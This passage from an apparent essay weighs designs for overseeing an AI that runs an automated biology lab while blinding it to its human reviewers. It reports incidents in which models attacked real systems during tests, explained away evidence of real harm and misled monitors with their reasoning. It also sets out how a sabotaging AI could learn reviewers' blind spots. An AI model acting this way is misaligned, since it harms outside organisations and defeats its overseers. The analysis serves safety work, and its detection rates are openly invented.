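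People can find some of these problems afterwards. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the researchers later corrected their paper. People outside a restricted AI's laboratory could check its conclusions in the same way without the AI learning of it. Such a check would help with a false claim about an enzyme, but would come too late to stop a dangerous experiment.

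### An AI that believes nobody is there

In a laboratory with no reviewers and few technicians, a restricted AI would have little evidence that its experiments could affect anyone. Its developers might also tell it that the laboratory was a simulation, to discourage it from thinking about the people outside. Anthropic's models have shown what can go wrong when an AI has false information about its surroundings.

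Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a fuller assessment that September. In each test, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and asked it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. A misconfiguration had connected the model to the real internet.

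In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, it described the environment as simulated in its written reasoning.

Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real systems only because they believed the simulation story. By September, it had concluded that this view was too generous, because the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task even when it might cause harm. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might hurt somebody, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

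Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. An internal research model first decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. It carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

All of these models knew an enormous amount about people, and their task was to break into computers with the usual safeguards switched off, so we can't estimate from these incidents how often an AI designing enzymes would do harm. They do show that an AI can hurt people while claiming not to believe they exist, and that a false account of its surroundings gives it an excuse to ignore evidence that they do. A restricted AI might do the same without biased reasoning, because it would know too little about people to recognise signs of them.

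A laboratory could reduce this danger by telling the AI that its experiments are real and can injure living things. That would reveal almost nothing about how people think or decide. This warning would not have been enough for Opus 4.7, which knew its target was real, so the laboratory would also need to state clearly what the AI is allowed to do.

Anthropic also tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably. But a new set of monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. An AI reviewer that replaces the biologist might therefore also be persuaded to approve an experiment. A hazard classifier would be safer if it saw only the sequence and protocol, not the restricted AI's arguments for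 them.

### How much autonomy laboratories should have

Helleckes and colleagues favour hybrid laboratories, in which automated processes run alongside manual ones and people oversee both, partly because some work is too rare or too expensive to automate. They also want to avoid an unattended laboratory making a virus more dangerous or producing a controlled drug, though they consider both unlikely. In their laboratories, a person would have to step in whenever a measurement fell outside the expected range.

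*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) similarly recommends that scientists set goals and limits, verify results and control decisions with serious consequences. One reason it gives is that biological experiments often fail without any obvious sign, for example through contamination or mixed-up samples.

Shetty would like autonomous laboratories to do far more science, but expects some manual work to remain. Shetty estimates that people still do about 99% of science by hand, and thinks this wastes opportunities. Ginkgo sells equipment for automated laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the scale of the OpenAI project supports the argument. Reviewing each of the 36,000 mixtures for five minutes would have taken a biologist 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

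Ginkgo's staff avoided this by approving a range of experiments rather than each experiment separately. They fixed the permitted ingredients and volumes, then let GPT-5 choose within those limits. This would work well with a restricted AI, because one decision about a range reveals much less about the reviewers than thousands of decisions about individual experiments.

Approving a range of experiments in advance works only when people can tell that everything in the range is safe. That is fairly easy for mixtures of known ingredients that make a familiar protein, and much harder for new enzymes invented by an AI. Some automated laboratories have already stopped setting a range in advance. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) describes a system called AutoDNA, whose AI agents decided for themselves which conditions to explore when improving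 a method of making DNA. The agents reached an average yield of 97.7% per step on a short test sequence. A reviewer could not have approved the range of experiments beforehand, because the agents chose it as they went along.

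## The designs compared on one example

Suppose the enzyme project produces 1,000 proposals in a year and ten of them are hazardous. All the detection rates in this example are invented, because nobody has measured any of these designs with a restricted AI.

At the start of the year, a gatekeeper who explains each refusal stops 90% of hazards. As the AI learns what the gatekeeper overlooks, the rate falls steadily to 70% by the end of the year. If the hazards arrive evenly through the year, the gatekeeper stops 80% of them on average.

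A blinded relay passes only a yes or no to the AI. The reviewer behind it can't question the AI and so stops only 85% of hazards, but that rate holds steady because the AI learns so little. Machine screening with no reviewers stops 60% of them.

In a tiered scheme, machines screen every proposal and send the 100 most suspicious to blinded reviewers. Those 100 include eight of the ten hazards, and the reviewers stop 85% of the eight. The other two hazards go ahead without human review.

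| Design | Hazards stopped | Hazards missed | Information from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper who gives reasons | 90%, falling to 70% | 2 | about 15,000 bits |
| Blinded yes-or-no relay | 85% | 1.5 | at most 286 bits |
| Machine screening alone | 60% | 4 | none |
| Machines, then blinded reviewers | 68% | 3.2 | at most 100 bits |

The 15,000 and 286 bits are the earlier estimates for a year with 50 refusals. The limit of 100 bits allows one bit for each of the 100 proposals the reviewers decide on, and would drop to 47 bits if they refused only ten.

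The last two columns partly overlap. Inside the laboratory, the gatekeeper's explanations do harm by lowering the detection rate, and the table already counts that harm as missed hazards. The bits matter separately only if the AI could use what it learned elsewhere, such as in a later project or on the people who decide how much freedom to give it.

### What decides the ranking

The relay beats the gatekeeper here only because the gatekeeper's detection rate falls so much. If the AI learned nothing useful from the explanations, the gatekeeper would miss one hazard and come first. The two designs would tie if the gatekeeper's detection rate ended the year at 80%.

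The length of the project matters for the same reason. Over the first 500 proposals, the gatekeeper catches an average of 85% of hazards, the same as the relay. If the project ran for 2,000 proposals and the gatekeeper's catch rate kept falling at the same pace, it would miss six hazards out of 20, while the relay would miss three.

Whether the rate falls depends largely on why the AI proposes hazardous experiments. An AI attempting sabotage would use the explanations to find gaps in the gatekeeper's checks. If the AI is making honest mistakes, it has no reason to hide them where the gatekeeper won't look, though rewarding it for approvals could still push its mistakes there. Explanations might also help such an AI avoid repeating its mistakes. If they prevented a quarter of the hazards, the gatekeeper would tie with the relay even if the rate fell all the way to 70%.

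Nobody knows how large the fall would be. The disputed study by Wen and colleagues measured an effect of similar size, but in chatbots.

The estimate for machine screening depends mainly on the assumed share of hazards that resemble known ones. A program that stops 97% of known hazards and no others would stop about 60% overall if nearly four hazards in ten were new. It would match the relay if only one in eight were new. A project that makes small changes to well-studied enzymes might meet that condition, but one that invents proteins probably wouldn't.

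The tiered scheme depends on how well the machines sort proposals. Even perfect reviewers would miss the two hazards that never reach them. They might well catch more than 85% of the rest, since they would read a tenth as many proposals, and 8% of those would be hazardous instead of 1%. In the visual search experiments, people missed far fewer targets when targets were more common.

The laboratory could also refuse all 100 flagged proposals without asking anyone. It would then miss only two hazards, fewer than the full tiered scheme, and no information would leak from reviewers, but it would lose 92 harmless experiments. In this example, reviewers therefore serve to let harmless experiments go ahead, and in doing so they let through an extra 1.2 hazards on average. That trade-off might be good for work on plastic-digesting enzymes but terrible for work on viruses.

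Adding an erasure lottery to the relay, with 10% of proposals erased, would raise its expected misses from 1.5 to 2.35.

### Matching the design to the hazard

In harmless chemistry, such as adjusting the proportions of familiar ingredients, a missed hazard might ruin a batch. Machine screening alone is probably enough if people have approved the range of ingredients and somebody occasionally repeats a measurement to catch misleading results.

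The tiered scheme suits work that is mostly routine but occasionally dangerous, such as making small changes to a known enzyme. Machines can detect most of the hazards in this work, and reviewers can approve harmless proposals that the machines flag. The relay makes most sense for new proteins with uncertain functions, especially in a long project. These proteins need a reviewer for every proposal, because machines are worst at detecting hazards unlike those on their lists.

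For dangerous pathogens, one missed hazard may outweigh any amount of leakage, so a gatekeeper who can question the AI is worth having, even though the questions reveal what worries people. But none of the four designs is good enough by itself. Even the relay would let at least one of the ten hazards through about 80% of the time.

If two independent gatekeepers each stopped 90% of hazards and either could refuse a proposal, that chance would fall to about 10%. To maintain their detection rates, the laboratory could run short projects and start each with a fresh copy of the AI, which would receive the earlier results but not the explanations. Even a 10% chance is far too high for the worst pathogens, so for those the laboratory should let people choose the experiments and use the AI only to analyse the results, or not do the work at all.

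The new American policy on high-risk research also bases the level of review on how dangerous the research is. It requires extra panels for risky projects and bans funding for the most dangerous ones. Institutions must first assess all their federally funded life-science research, including projects that nobody yet considers risky, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

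Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology, notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers creating mirror organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Wain-Hobson also welcomes case-by-case oversight of the grey areas, because no set of lists could cover everything biologists might try.

A restricted AI's laboratory would have to sort individual proposals as well as whole projects, and an AI attempting sabotage would try to get its proposals classified as harmless. This matters because the machines in the tiered scheme overlook two hazards. A laboratory could also send reviewers a random sample of the unflagged proposals, but a 10% sample would include neither hazard about 81% of the time.

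### Whether a superintelligence could infer everything anyway

The relay is worth its inconvenience only if hiding the reviewers keeps the AI ignorant of them. Armstrong doubts that restricting what an AI receives will keep it ignorant. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which draws on *Thinking inside the box*, ranks this restriction below resetting the AI after each run and below running the AI inside several layers of simulated computers.

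Armstrong's argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. No method can calculate this length for every piece of data, but a superintelligence could estimate it better than people can. It might therefore find patterns in a question that the people asking had missed.

If Armstrong is right, the relay's detection rate would fall too. Suppose it fell by 20 percentage points over the year, the same amount as the gatekeeper's, from 85% to 65%. The relay would miss 2.5 hazards and the gatekeeper two, so the laboratory would do better to let its reviewers talk to the AI.

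One reply is that even a superintelligence needs suitable evidence. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues this against Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder, so no amount of intelligence could recover the attraction from the video. Each further frame also adds less, and the two-thousandth shows almost nothing that the first twenty didn't.

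titotal illustrates the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have deduced either theory from the pictures.

This reply works better for some facts about people than for others. A year of yes-or-no decisions about enzymes says little about whether the biologist is lonely or in debt, but it is very good evidence of which enzymes the biologist refuses, which is the information an AI attempting sabotage needs.

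The 286-bit limit applies even to a superintelligence. Armstrong allows that people may know how much information they are giving away in certain closed situations, and a relay that sends one of two symbols at a fixed time is close to such a situation. But 286 bits is not a tiny amount, since 33 bits are in principle enough to pick out one person from everyone alive. The biologist's decisions, however, would mostly carry information about something else.

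The problem description and the experimental results are much less restricted, and the AI receives them under all four designs. If they already reveal most of what there is to know about the reviewers, blinding them would make little difference. This seems unlikely in biochemistry, because an enzyme's behaviour doesn't depend on who reviewed the experiment.

Armstrong does see a use for restricting input when several AIs check each other. If their owners ask them the same question and prevent them from communicating, a lie works only if they all tell the same one. That is less likely if they have different motives and don't know each other's. A laboratory could ask several restricted AIs to design a measurement for the same enzyme, then investigate any AI whose proposed test made its own enzyme look unusually good.

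### Whether the AI would soon learn about people

Shah objects that a system far more capable than people would quickly learn about them once it had a reason to. Experiments on much smaller models give this some support. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld the training signal for particular skills and then measured how much the models learned without it.

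In one experiment, models learned to predict chess moves but received no training on how to reply when in check, as happened on about 7% of boards. One of these models gave roughly half its probability to moves that left the king in check. But when it ranked only the legal replies, its top choice matched the human player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. It had learned much of how to reply to check from training on other positions.

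Marosi and Antal then restored the missing training. The chess models that had progressed furthest learned the skill from less than 1% of the data a new model needed, or up to 7.5% including the steps used to restart training. For a larger language model trained without the names of countries' capitals, the figure fell from 15% to 1.8% over the last three stages they tested.

The gap between these models and fully trained ones widened as training went on, even as it became easier to close. If the same is true of knowledge of people, a restricted AI would fall further behind ordinary models in understanding people but need less and less evidence to catch up. A leak that did no harm early in the enzyme project might be useful to the AI a year later. The laboratory would have to tighten its restrictions as the AI improved, or end the project.

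However, the chess models had a lot of closely related material to learn from. When Marosi and Antal also withheld training on other positions where a move would expose the king, they estimated that the rest of the data contributed 63% less to the skill. Withholding random positions reduced the contribution by 19% or 33%. Chemistry has much less in common with psychology than one chess position has with another, so it should help an AI less in learning psychology. Reasoning about agents in general would help more.

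The experiments also suggest that keeping knowledge out works better than removing it later. Chess models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned it and then had it removed. A laboratory that trained the AI on the biologist's comments and later removed that knowledge would probably get much weaker protection than one that never showed the AI the comments.

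Shah's objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on the AI's ignorance indefinitely, but delaying what it learns can still be useful. If the AI stays ignorant until the laboratory has found the enzyme, the laboratory can switch the AI off before it learns what was withheld.

### Models that have already read the internet

Another objection is that blinding comes too late, because the models that now do laboratory work already have so much information about people. Blinding could still hide from them that a particular biologist never checks the control experiments, but it could not remove their general knowledge of people.

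Developers who want a restricted AI can train a new model on filtered data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by filtering medical content out of the training data for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used a program to identify medical words and phrases and filtered only those, so the models could still learn from the rest of each document.

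The largest model filtered by words and phrases predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, since the resulting model matched an ordinary one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The models filtered by words and phrases scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than ordinary models on biology and not noticeably worse on other sciences. Filtering was more effective in larger models.

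Removing information about people from the training data would be much harder than removing medical information. Medical terms are fairly easy to recognise, but human judgement affects which experiments scientists publish and how they explain them. Even a small amount left behind could matter. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in its English training documents.

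A filtered model can also use information it is given later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on data filtered to remove biology that could help somebody make a weapon. The models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. But when a question came with a passage containing the answer, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

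This makes the gatekeeper's explanations risky even if the restricted AI's training data contained nothing about people. The AI might not be able to work out from chemistry that the biologist skims long protocols, but it could use that fact as soon as somebody mentioned it.

The larger obstacle may be that nobody wants to pay for a restricted AI. General models can already design experiments, and Shah expected an AI to learn good reasoning much more easily from people than by discovering it alone. Filtering can probably produce a model that knows far less about people than today's models do, but nobody knows whether it would be a good enough scientist.

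### Where the boxing analogy fails

A boxed AI affects the world through words, so it can do harm only if somebody reads and acts on them. This is why Chalmers advises keeping information about people out of the box.

An experiment has physical effects regardless of who reads about it. If robots make a toxic protein, it is toxic whether the AI intended harm or didn't even know that people exist. The AI could also cause this harm by mistake, without persuading anyone of anything. Restricting what the AI knows about its reviewers may make sabotage harder, but it doesn't make a dangerous molecule safe.

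The restriction also covers only part of what an AI might know about people. An AI that designs medicines has to learn how human cells, nerves and immune systems work. That knowledge isn't a human model in the sense used here, but it is enough to make a poison.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends giving a boxed AI no way to handle objects and, ideally, little or no control over any machine with moving parts. Armstrong worries that an AI able to manufacture things could find many clever ways to escape. An automated laboratory contains much of the equipment this advice would rule out, such as robot arms, pumps and a machine that makes DNA to order. Even if a human must approve each experiment, every approval gives the AI some control over this equipment.

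In other ways, the analogy makes the laboratory look less safe than it is. A gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's games had to keep talking to the AI, and a single lapse lost the game. A biologist can ignore the AI's arguments and examine the sequence, because a toxin-like stretch looks the same however well the AI defends it. Sealed cabinets and filtered air can also contain many mistakes that somebody has approved. These precautions work equally well however much the AI knows about people.
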